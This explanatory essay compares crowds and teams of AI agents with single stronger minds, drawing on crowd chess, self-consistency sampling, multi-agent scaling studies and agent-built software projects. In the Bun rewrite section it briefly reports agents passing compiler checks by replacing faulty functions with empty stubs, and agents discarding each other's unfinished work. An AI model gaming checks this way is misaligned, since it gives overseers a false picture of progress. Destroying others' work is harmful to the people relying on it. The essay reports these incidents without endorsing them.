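The World did better in 2025 against the top-rated player Magnus Carlsen. Chess.com's *Announcing* (2025) set out similar rules, with 24 hours for each vote, and predicted that Carlsen would almost certainly win. The pieces started in a partly random arrangement, so nobody could rely on known openings. The site bans chess programs in such games, though it's hard to know whether every voter obeyed.

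TarjeiJS's Chess.com article *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that more than 143,000 people took part and cast 508,000 votes. That is about 16,000 votes for each of the World's 32 moves, so on average roughly one participant in nine voted on each move. The World forced a draw by making the same position occur three times.

The votes were far from independent. Dane Mattson, one of five coaches, described the first 14 moves in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*. On move five, early voters rushed to vote for a bishop move that would have lost a piece. The coaches and other members argued against it, and it lost by only about 700 votes.

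On move 12 a similar effort failed, and the crowd advanced a pawn, which Mattson considered a tragic mistake. Carlsen was pleased at first, but he told Chess.com that the move turned out to be good because it gave the World an idea he had overlooked. The crowd may have judged this move better than the coaches did, although the coaches had saved it from a blunder on move five. After the pawn move, the team's active members began to agree on good replies before Carlsen moved, so they could vote early and attract other voters.

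We can't tell from these games how much having more people helps. Each match was a single game, and strong players draw often. The crowds included masters, so a group of five or ten people might have done as well as the whole crowd. A strong player who commented under Nielsen's essay argues that this was true in 1999, and that Krush and a few grandmasters mattered far more than the thousands of voters.

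The slow pace is another problem. The same commenter plays games at about one move a day and finds it hard to beat people rated 1,000 points below him, whom he could beat blindfolded at normal speed. With a day to think, they can look up openings and try out moves on a board. Some of the World's strength may therefore have come from the extra time, which would also have helped Krush if she had played alone. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the game lasted six and a half weeks. Subtracting the World's voting time leaves Carlsen about ten hours per move, but he was also busy with other things and won two tournaments during those weeks.

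A cleaner test would have the same people choose moves alone, without seeing recommendations or each other's votes, and would combine their choices over hundreds of games. One of them would then play the same opponents with more time per move. People willing to do this are hard to find, but the test is easy to run with language models.

### Separate answers from language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question again can therefore produce different reasoning and a different answer. Researchers call asking the same question many times "repeated sampling".

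Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that taking a vote among such answers, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of the models of the time on grade-school mathematics by up to about 18 percentage points. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues took many more samples, giving a model real programming problems and checking its solutions with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt, and when it made 250 attempts, at least one solution passed for 56%.

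Brown and colleagues sampled many answers from a model for each of a set of mathematics problems. The chance that at least one answer was right kept rising up to 10,000 samples. But the accuracy of picking an answer by majority vote, or by having a second model score the answers, stopped improving after a few hundred. By then the vote had found the model's most common answer, and the right answer was sometimes a rare one that neither method could pick out.

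Even with a perfect checker, the share of unsolved problems in a test usually shrinks much more slowly than the chance of failing on a single problem, which falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, attributes this to the many problems that a model very rarely solves. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts. If every problem had a success probability of 50%, only about 0.2% would be left. Once the easy problems are solved, most of the computation goes to problems that need hundreds or thousands of attempts.

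Since 2025, several companies have sold modes that reason in parallel. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on a problem at once and compares their answers. OpenAI says GPT-5 Pro uses parallel computation while it answers. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini develops several ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers, so its lines of thought are not entirely separate. The companies publish few details about how many lines of thought their systems run or how they combine them, and comparisons with the standard modes rarely use equal computation.

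In February 2025, Anthropic gave more detail about an experiment with its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 78.2% on a set of difficult science questions with one long chain of thought. It scored 84.8% when it used as much computation as 256 separate samples and another model chose among the answers. The gain is useful, but it took several hundred times the computation.

### One long chain or many short ones

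A fair comparison gives one longer chain the same computation as the separate samples, such as one chain of 32,000 tokens against eight of 4,000. The eight can run in parallel and finish much sooner, so a test with equal computation but no deadline favors the long chain.

Some experiments have found that the long chain does better. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model in long reasoning, then made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The added thinking raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Voting among up to 64 answers from the model as it was before that training scored lower, but this comparison mixes the benefit of longer chains with the benefit of training.

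Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra ran a more direct comparison in *The Sequential Edge* (2025), using five models and three sets of hard problems. At the same token budget, chains that built on earlier attempts beat votes among independent chains in about 96% of the settings they tried.

Others have found the opposite. Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), found that when reasoning models answered the same question several times, the correct solutions were often shorter than the wrong ones. Longer solutions contained more attempts by the model to revise its own work, which often didn't help. Separate samples made better use of extra computation. (Length is partly a symptom here, since a model that is stuck tends to write more.)

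In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues likewise prompted models to continue after they had finished. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. Using the same budget to generate separate chains and take a vote gave up to 20% higher accuracy.

Hao Wen and colleagues attribute such failures to poor first steps, which commit a model to an approach it rarely abandons. For *ParaThinker* (2025), they trained two small models to write several separate lines of reasoning and then an answer based on all of them. With eight lines, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger, while answers took only about 7% longer. Because the lines are separate, a bad start in one doesn't affect the others, although several may happen to start with the same mistake.

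These results conflict less than they seem to, because "longer" means different things. More tokens help a model that still has useful steps to take. But if a model has to keep writing after it has finished its solution, it can only check or change what it wrote, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Short samples can't replace a long chain of dependent steps when a problem needs one.

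Most of these experiments also used competition problems with short final answers, which are easy to count in a vote. Voting among eight different designs for an aircraft engine would be much harder. Companies have since trained newer models to use much longer chains well, so the point where extra length stops helping has probably moved.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A simple formula shows what decides between the two uses of computation. Suppose a mind that uses x units of computation estimates a number with an error variance of c/xᵃ, where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how quickly more thinking improves the estimate. If N minds divide a budget B equally, each has B/N units and an error variance of c(N/B)ᵃ. If their errors are independent, averaging divides this by N, which leaves

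(c/Bᵃ) × Nᵃ⁻¹

The part in brackets is the variance for one mind with the whole budget, so splitting the budget helps only if a is less than 1. Pooling the answers of a hundred minds gives a tenth of the single mind's variance if a is 0.5, but a hundred times as much if a is 2.

When a is 1, splitting makes no difference. In an opinion poll, for example, 1,000 interviews give the same precision whether one interviewer does them all or ten do 100 each. The exponent is higher when later steps build on earlier ones. For example, we can find the square root of 2 by starting from a guess g and repeatedly replacing it with the average of g and 2/g, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits each time. Starting from 1.5, one person who does this ten times gets more than a thousand correct digits. If ten people each do it once, they all get the same three correct digits, and averaging their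 answers doesn't add any more.

A mind with an exponent below 1 would gain more from extra time by starting again from scratch and averaging the results than by continuing its work. Many people and language models may be like this, especially after they have run out of ideas. But a designer could fix this by making the system start over at the right moments. The rule therefore favors many minds over one badly managed mind, but not over the ideal single AI, which could run separate attempts itself whenever they were the best use of the hardware.

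Shared errors limit how many minds the budget should be split among. If the minds' errors have correlation r, the variance of the pooled answer relative to one mind with the whole budget is Nᵃ(r + (1 − r)/N), which is lowest at about N = (1 − a)(1 − r)/(ar). In the table, a = 0.5 and the single mind's variance is 1.

| Number of minds | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
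| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 81 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2.05 |

If the minds' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, nine minds are best and 81 are no better than one. Beyond nine, each mind has so little computation that its answer gets worse faster than averaging can compensate. Splitting would be even less useful if every mind's estimate were wrong in the same direction because it stopped too early.

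Combining the answers also uses computation. If each mind thinks for x tokens, and reporting and reading its result takes another c₀ tokens, a budget of B tokens allows B/(x + c₀) minds. If their errors are independent, the best choice is x = c₀ × a/(1 − a). At a = 0.5, x equals c₀, so half the budget should go to thinking and half to reports. With more minds than this, reports would take up most of the budget.

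Liu, Kong and Pei extend this calculation to organizations. A model that can read 200,000 tokens can combine at most 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each, so a larger group needs levels, with each reader passing a summary upward. In their formula, repeated averaging makes the variance fall as N⁻ᵗ, where t depends on the group size and the correlation between errors. Organizing many minds beats strengthening one only if t is greater than a. Without shared errors, t is 1 and the condition reduces to the simple rule. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, t is about 0.72, so a must be below that.

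But this formula probably overstates the benefit of levels. For a hundred minds in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 and no errors in communication, it leaves 3.6% of one mind's variance. Averaging all hundred directly leaves 10.9% if every pair has that correlation. The average of ten equal groups' averages is the average of all hundred, so grouping can't reduce the variance further. The formula gives a lower figure because Liu, Kong and Pei apply the same correlation again at each level, which implies that minds in different groups have a correlation of only about 0.02. Teams with different training might come close to that, but copies of one mind would not.

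On yes-or-no questions, a mind's lead is the amount by which it is right more often than wrong. If minds are only slightly better than chance and a single mind's lead grows in proportion to xᵝ, independent votes counted in one place are the better use of a large budget when β is below about 0.5. This is the same rule as before, because variance is a squared quantity.

When votes pass through many levels, each level multiplies a small lead by a fixed factor. For groups of three, the factor is

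(1 − 2e) × (r + 1.5(1 − r))

where e is the chance that a reader misunderstands a vote. With r = 0.2 and e = 10%, it is 1.12, so the lead grows from level to level until it approaches a ceiling. With e = 15% it is 0.98, and the lead shrinks until the top of the organization does no better than a coin toss. Liu, Kong and Pei call this sudden change a phase transition. A slightly worse line of communication turns an organization that adds information into one that destroys it.

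A factor above 1 does not guarantee that the organization will do better than a single mind with the same total computation. Seven levels of groups of three contain 2,187 minds, and a factor of 1.12 per level multiplies their small lead by only 2.2. One mind with 2,187 times the computation would do better if β were above about 0.1. In general, the organization does better only if its exponent s, the logarithm of the factor divided by the logarithm of the group size, exceeds β. Liu, Kong and Pei tested their predictions in simulations that make the same assumptions, so they have checked the mathematics but not whether it fits real teams of models.

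For a language model, no single exponent is likely to hold at every length. If a problem takes about 10,000 tokens of reasoning, four chains of 2,500 tokens will all fail, and one chain of 10,000 may succeed. Up to that length, tokens are far more useful in one chain than split among several. If the model then only rechecks its answer, a second chain helps more than another 10,000 tokens in the first. The best way to divide a fixed number of tokens would be to make each chain just long enough to finish and run as many chains as possible, but for a new problem nobody knows that length beforehand.

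## Splitting one problem among cooperating minds

Voting can make an answer more reliable, but not faster. If one editor needs 50 years to write a dictionary, a thousand editors who each write a whole dictionary and then vote for the best one also need 50 years. To finish sooner, they have to take different letters of the alphabet, tell each other when one entry refers to another, and merge everything into one book with a consistent style. A lone editor spends no time on this coordination, so cooperating is faster only when dividing the work saves more time than the coordination takes.

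### When explaining takes longer than doing

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a small-town chess player called Mr. Humman loses to Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master who is playing two other people and editing an essay at the same time. Humman then suggests that they play as a team, reasoning that each must have strengths the other lacks, but Assi declines.

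Humman later appeals to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that a country that is better at producing everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse. Another character, Tessa, replies that the law assumes shipping is cheap. If one country were on Mars, the rocket fuel would cost far more than the goods. Explaining a chess question to Humman would take Assi much longer than answering it himself, because Assi's brain works faster than he can talk, and partly without words. He would also have to check Humman's answers, which would often mean doing the work again.

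Let t be the time the stronger mind would need to do a piece of work itself, e the time it needs to explain the piece to a helper, and c the time it needs to check and take in the answer. Handing over the piece saves the stronger mind time only if

e + c < t

The helper's speed doesn't matter if the stronger mind has something else to do meanwhile. If Assi can judge a position in five seconds but needs two minutes to describe the problem, he should judge it himself. But suppose he wants a list of the openings his next opponent has played in 300 games, which would take him 20 hours to compile. He could explain the task in five minutes, and Humman could make the list. Strong players use weaker helpers in this way, and Kasparov had human assistants in his game against the World.

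So Tessa's argument is about small pieces of work. It also applies to equal minds, although they have less reason to redo each other's work. If explaining and checking a five-minute piece would take ten minutes, handing it over isn't worthwhile, however many minds are idle.

A long explanation can be worthwhile when the helper has different knowledge. Assi tells Humman that Humman must know many things Assi doesn't, just not about chess. To find oil, a company may need a geologist, a geophysicist and a petroleum engineer. Each would need years to learn the others' fields, so t is measured in years, but they can explain what they need from each other in hours or days. Such a team can do far better than three geologists. Its advantage is over a single specialist, though, and one system that knew all three fields would not need the explanations.

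### A tree of small questions

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a much finer division of work, called HCH. A person gets a question and limited time to answer it, but can send smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Christiano wanted to define the answer a person would reach with almost unlimited help, as a possible target for training AI. Researchers use the term factored cognition for the general idea that many people could solve a hard problem together even if each saw only a small part of it.

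Suppose everyone above the bottom level of such a tree spends 10 minutes dividing their question into ten smaller ones and another 10 minutes combining the answers, while each person on the bottom level spends 10 minutes answering one question. With six rounds of division, the tree contains 1,111,111 people and the work takes 130 minutes. One person doing all the work would need about 23 years without sleep.

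But people often don't know what to ask next until they have seen an answer. If everyone sends five questions, waits for the answers, and then sends the other five, the time roughly doubles at each level, and the tree takes about 32 hours. If everyone asks one question at a time, it takes 23 years again.

Mistakes also add up. If an answer depends on ten others that are each right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. With a hundred, it is about 37%. The tree therefore needs some people to check the answers that others produce.

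Critics doubt that small written questions can capture everything an expert knows. Assi, for example, has a feeling for where a game is heading that he probably couldn't write down. The crowd with its slips of paper could still beat him by following the steps of a chess program, but only very inefficiently.

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested the idea with human participants. In relay programming, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and some notes to someone new to the problem. Participants solved some of their problems this way, so at least some programming can be done despite such interruptions. But only one person works at a time, and each newcomer has to spend part of the ten minutes reading. The experiment therefore tests whether notes can replace memory rather than whether a group can finish sooner.

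In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought divided the task of judging short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could reject some false claims because one step looked implausible. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. These were small experiments with people who had little practice working this way, so they show that dividing the task is difficult but not that it must fail.

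### Adding people to a late project

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It comes from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM. People who know the project have to spend time training the newcomers, and everyone then has more people to keep informed.

Suppose five programmers have one month of work left, or five person-months. Their manager adds five newcomers, who contribute nothing for a month and take up half of the first group's time. At the end of the month, 2.5 person-months of work remain, so the ten programmers need about another week and the project finishes late. If four months of work had remained for the original five, the larger team would have finished in 2.75 months. With these numbers, adding people delays the project only if it has less than a month and a half to go.

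A team of simulated minds might avoid having to train each new member. One mind could learn the project and then be copied, so that every newcomer started with an experienced member's knowledge. Copying wouldn't reduce how much the members need to communicate afterwards.

The n(n − 1)/2 pairs in Gunther's formula represent those messages. If every pair talked for half an hour a week, each member of a team of 81 would spend 40 hours a week talking. Most pairs can avoid talking only if the designers have divided the project so that most members don't need to know what most others are doing.

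### Five arrangements of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as web search and responding to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of agent team.

In independent teams, three agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In centralized teams, a fourth agent, the orchestrator, divided the task among the other three and combined their results over up to five rounds. In decentralized teams, three agents debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and let the agents exchange some messages directly.

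Kim and colleagues, of Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025 or earlier. The agents worked on six sets of tasks: answering questions for financial analysts, researching questions on the web, crafting objects in Minecraft, doing office work, fixing faults in real software, and solving problems at the command line. One older model was no longer available for the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The table shows the average success rate for three of the five arrangements.

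| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Minecraft crafting | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The headline figures are changes relative to the single agent's success rate. The centralized team's rate was 80.8% higher on financial analysis, and the independent team's was 70.0% lower on Minecraft crafting. On office work and web research, decentralized teams did best, with gains of 5.6% and 9.2%. The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

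The agents' logs help explain the extremes. A financial question often needs several kinds of information, so one agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could look at its operations, before the orchestrator combined the findings. A single agent searched for these one after another, and not very deeply. But crafting a wall in Minecraft took a single agent only three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place, and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft the wall.

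The agents in the independent teams never communicated, yet these teams achieved about 70% of the centralized teams' gain on financial analysis. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from searching more widely, and the rest from dividing the task and merging the results carefully. Answers were also scored against experts' checklists, so joining three answers may have helped just by covering more items.

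In Minecraft, the independent teams did worst of all, and messages between agents can't be the reason. Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than a single agent had, which probably left some members unable to finish. The 70% loss came from dividing a task that should have stayed whole. A data center of minds could avoid that loss by giving the task to one mind and leaving the others idle.

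The teams also seem to have used more computation than the single agent, although Kim and colleagues say that all arrangements had the same budget, with an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 between them. The centralized teams succeeded about as often as the single agent on average but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which is only possible if they used about three times as many tokens. If so, some of the gain on financial analysis came from extra computation, and the losses on other tasks look even worse.

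Anthropic described a similar case in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research questions, but such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance on a test of web research.

### How errors spread in the teams

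Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' written reasoning, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. When the analysis controlled for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no clear effect on success.

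The counts of particular mistakes are easier to interpret. A single agent left out something it had already established in 16% to 25% of cases. The rate fell to 8.3% in centralized teams, where the orchestrator read everyone's results, and to 11.2% in decentralized teams, but stayed at 24.1% in independent teams. More communication brought new mistakes, such as two agents misunderstanding each other or disagreeing about who should do what. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

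### When another agent stops helping

Kim and colleagues' best-known rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most reliable result, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that description suggests. The rule depends on a term in their analysis for whether adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. When they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, that term was no longer significant, though the term for how well a single agent does remained so.

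The averages also include exceptions. Decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already did 63% of the office work, while centralized teams did worse than a single agent that solved only 34% of the command-line problems. Still, it makes sense that a team has less to add when one agent rarely fails.

A formula based on these results picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had set aside for testing. They then tried three newer models on web research. The formula predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, but they didn't do best with any of them. Of 15 checks of the paper's broader findings, 11 succeeded. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, independent teams did worse than a single agent, as expected, but with two Gemini models they did slightly better. Kim and colleagues ran this check themselves on one set of tasks, so it is weak evidence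 about whether other researchers would get the same results elsewhere.

The best team size also varied. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the team size to the power of 1.7, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents. They based this curve on averages for the five arrangements, which had one to four agents. Arrangements with the same number of agents differed greatly.

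Some teams combined strong and weak models, as Humman had proposed to Assi. In teams led by an orchestrator, mixing models lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points compared with using only the stronger model. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong agents did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak agents, so the agents' ability apparently mattered more than the orchestrator's. In debates, one weaker member did little harm. A team of two copies of GPT-5 and one of the much weaker GPT-5 nano answered 56% of the web questions, compared with 50% for a team of only GPT-5. With 100 questions, this difference could easily be chance.

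### A compiler written by 16 agents

Two large programming projects in 2026 used more agents than these experiments and let them work for days. Both accounts come from Anthropic employees who used the company's model Claude, and neither project included a comparison with a single agent.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

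The agents had no orchestrator and couldn't send each other messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent put a file with the task's name in a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' changes. Merge conflicts were common, but the agents resolved them.

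Dividing the work was easy at first because there were hundreds of tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. When nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. For each attempt, he had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler do the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down further. This let different agents look for different faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

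This split one large failure into many small ones, but only because a working compiler already existed. A team designing the first drug of its kind has no finished drug to supply the parts it hasn't invented yet.

Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this. The compiler still produces slower programs than GCC does, even when all of GCC's optimizations are turned off. It also relies on GCC for a small part of starting Linux on some processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these weaknesses but only partly succeeded, which he attributes to the limits of the model.

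Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI now automates writing code, which makes design more important.

### Translating Bun with 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes having Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The agents took 11 days, and he thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

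Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a shared table. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with each other's work. They shared one copy of the code, and one of them used a command that set aside everybody's unfinished changes. Another restored changes, and then another command discarded unfinished work. Sumner banned all such commands, along with slow ones. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided 64 agents among four copies.

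Translating the files then went well, because each agent could see from the original code what its file had to do and how other files would use it. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept a bad justification for a change. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

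Next, Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but some parts depended on each other in circles. Agents had to decide where the code in each circle belonged before the rest of the work could continue. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner had the list sorted by part and file, and the 64 agents divided it up. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took about two days and fixing the errors took about 12 hours.

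Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They stopped within a few hours of Sumner changing the reviewers' instructions. The program then had to start without crashing before any agent could run Bun's tests. More agents could have shortened each stage, but they could not have fixed failing tests while the program still crashed at startup.

Bun's existing tests make about a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked on the new version without changes. Each failing test became a task for an agent, and the same test later showed whether the agent had succeeded. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026. Willison quotes an estimated cost of $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges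 its customers.

The number of tokens the agents wrote gives a rough idea of how much they worked in parallel. They wrote 690 million for Bun before the new version replaced the old one. At 50 tokens a second per agent, that equals about 15 agents writing nonstop for 11 days. For the compiler, 140 million tokens in two weeks equals only two or three agents. The other agents may have been reading, running tests or waiting, which a single agent would also have had to do, so these figures don't measure the speed-up. But they suggest that the 64 agents on Bun were far from 64 times as fast as one, and the 16 on the compiler far from 16 times as fast.

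In both projects, people had already made most of the decisions that the agents would otherwise have had to discuss. The agents translating Bun had its old code, and those writing the compiler had a published language and tests for it. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), by the AI company Cognition, gives an example of what can happen without a shared design. Two agents build parts of a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. One makes a background in the style of a different game, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Both agents have finished their parts, but whoever combines the parts has to start over or accept a mismatched game.

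### Shared memories

Simulated minds might not have to explain things in words. In Yudkowsky's story, Tessa imagines an AI that splits into a thousand telepathic instances, which share memories, insights and learned skills. The simplest version is a shared library where every mind can read what the others write.

Reading takes time too. Amodei's figures for AI systems imply that they read about ten times as fast as they write. If each of N such minds reads everything the others write, together they write N/(0.9 + 0.1N) times as much as one mind working alone. A hundred minds write about nine times as much, and no number of minds can write more than ten times as much. If they read a hundred times as fast as they write, the limit would be a hundred times. To exceed these limits, the minds have to skip some of what the others write, so some of them will miss things they needed.

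Copies of one language model could skip some of this reading. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token and uses them when it writes later tokens. An exact copy can load these numbers and continue as if it had read the text itself, though it still has to search through them as it works. A different model can't use them without translation.

Internal states can also carry more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 8,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each carries up to 128,000 bits, although much of this may be useless to the receiver. Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing such states could remove some of the overhead they measured, but their agents communicated only in text.

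Sharing everything would have drawbacks even if it took no time. Minds with the same memories tend to make the same mistakes, so a group that relies on independent attempts should keep some members' memories separate. Companies may also prefer messages in ordinary language because people can read them and notice when something goes wrong.

### When a group becomes one mind

Richard Ngo, in *AGIs as collectives* (2020), compares a group of generally intelligent AIs with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work. He points out that human language carries far less information than thought does, but that AIs could exchange data at any rate their designers allow. He still expects the single AI's parts to work together more efficiently, because training has fitted them to each other. He thinks a human with a brain twice as large would, for the same reason, be much more intelligent than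 two people working together. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

A group can change its rules, its teams and the way information flows, while a single AI's parts fit together more rigidly. But a group is harder to train, because it may be unclear who deserves the credit for a success. Ngo gives the example of an agent that gets in the others' way when it starts to learn a new skill. The group's results get worse for a while, so the agent learns to stop trying.

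A commenter under Ngo's essay doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. Christiano, for example, proposed training a single model to imitate a person who can consult many helpers, then letting the person consult copies of that model, and repeating the process. If the imitation were perfect, one network would reproduce the thinking of an enormous tree of people and give the same answers, so it could be counted as either one AI or many.

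The commenter suggests a test in which all the cables between two sets of computers are cut. If both sides still pursue goals effectively, there were already several AIs. Applied to humans, this test strangely implies that an intact brain might already contain two minds. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibers, and afterwards each half can respond to things that the other hasn't seen.

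When minds divide up work, the size of the smallest piece worth handing over matters more than what the system is called. If a piece takes time t and the messages about it take time e, the minds spend a share t/(t + e) of their time on the work itself. To keep this share at 90% or more, a piece must take at least nine times as long as its messages. That means nine minutes if the messages take a minute, but only nine milliseconds if they take one millisecond, in which case minds could hand over half-formed thoughts instead of finished reports.

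No particular bandwidth turns a group into one mind by this measure, since the pieces just get smaller as messages get faster. A fast connection is also useless if the receiver can't interpret what arrives. The two halves of a brain develop together from before birth, so each learns to use the other's signals. Two adults whose brains were joined by an equally fast connection would at first receive mostly noise, and simulated minds that had always worked alone might also need to train together for a long time.

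## Many researchers or faster researchers

The world employs far more researchers than it did a century ago, and economists have tried to work out what the extra ones contribute. Their results suggest what a data center could gain from running more copies of minds that do research.

### The equation for new ideas

Let N be the number of researchers in a field and A the level of its technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Economists who study growth often assume that A improves each year by a percentage proportional to

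N^L / A^b

The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. The exponent L, which economists usually write as the Greek letter lambda, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if L is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if L is 0.5.

Multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 therefore raises the rate of progress about 32 times if L is 0.5 and 178 times if L is 0.75. Making the existing researchers 1,000 times faster raises it 1,000 times, whatever L is, as long as their experiments speed up too, because the same history then takes place in a thousandth of the time. Matching that rate only by adding researchers would take a million times as many if L is 0.5 and 10,000 times as many if L is 0.75.

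A data center could also run something in between. A million minds at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 100,000 minds at a hundred times human speed. But the smaller, faster group makes progress 3.2 times as fast if L is 0.5, and 1.8 times as fast if L is 0.75.

These figures are for multiplying the whole workforce. Adding 1,000 equally good copies to a field that already has 1,000 researchers only doubles its workforce, which speeds up progress by 41% if L is 0.5.

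### Why twice the researchers may find less than twice as much

Researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have chosen. On average, 10 researchers try between nine and ten different ideas and 20 try about 18, which corresponds to an L of 0.93. But 100 researchers try about 63 ideas and 200 try about 87, which corresponds to an L of only 0.45. So L isn't a constant, and in this example it falls as the field gets more crowded. Researchers could avoid the overlap by claiming ideas on a shared list, as Carlini's agents claimed tasks, but only until every idea had someone working on it.

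Researchers working in parallel may also compete to make the same discovery. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter points out that James Watson and Francis Crick were competing with groups around the world to find the structure of DNA, and that others would have found it within months. The extra groups could therefore bring the discovery forward only a little.

A field that hires its best people first gets less from each later hire. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this by dividing research spending by the wages of educated workers, so that less talented researchers, who earn less, count for less. Copies of one model wouldn't have this problem, because the thousandth copy is as good as the first. But they would tend to find the same ideas promising, and so duplicate more of each other's work.

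Finally, researchers need each other's results. If every chemist in a field is waiting for a better microscope, more chemists won't help.

Bloom and colleagues expect such losses to be larger when a field doubles in one year than when it grows gradually. A data center could multiply its researchers overnight, so its L might be lower than a value estimated from decades of human science.

### How little anyone knows about L

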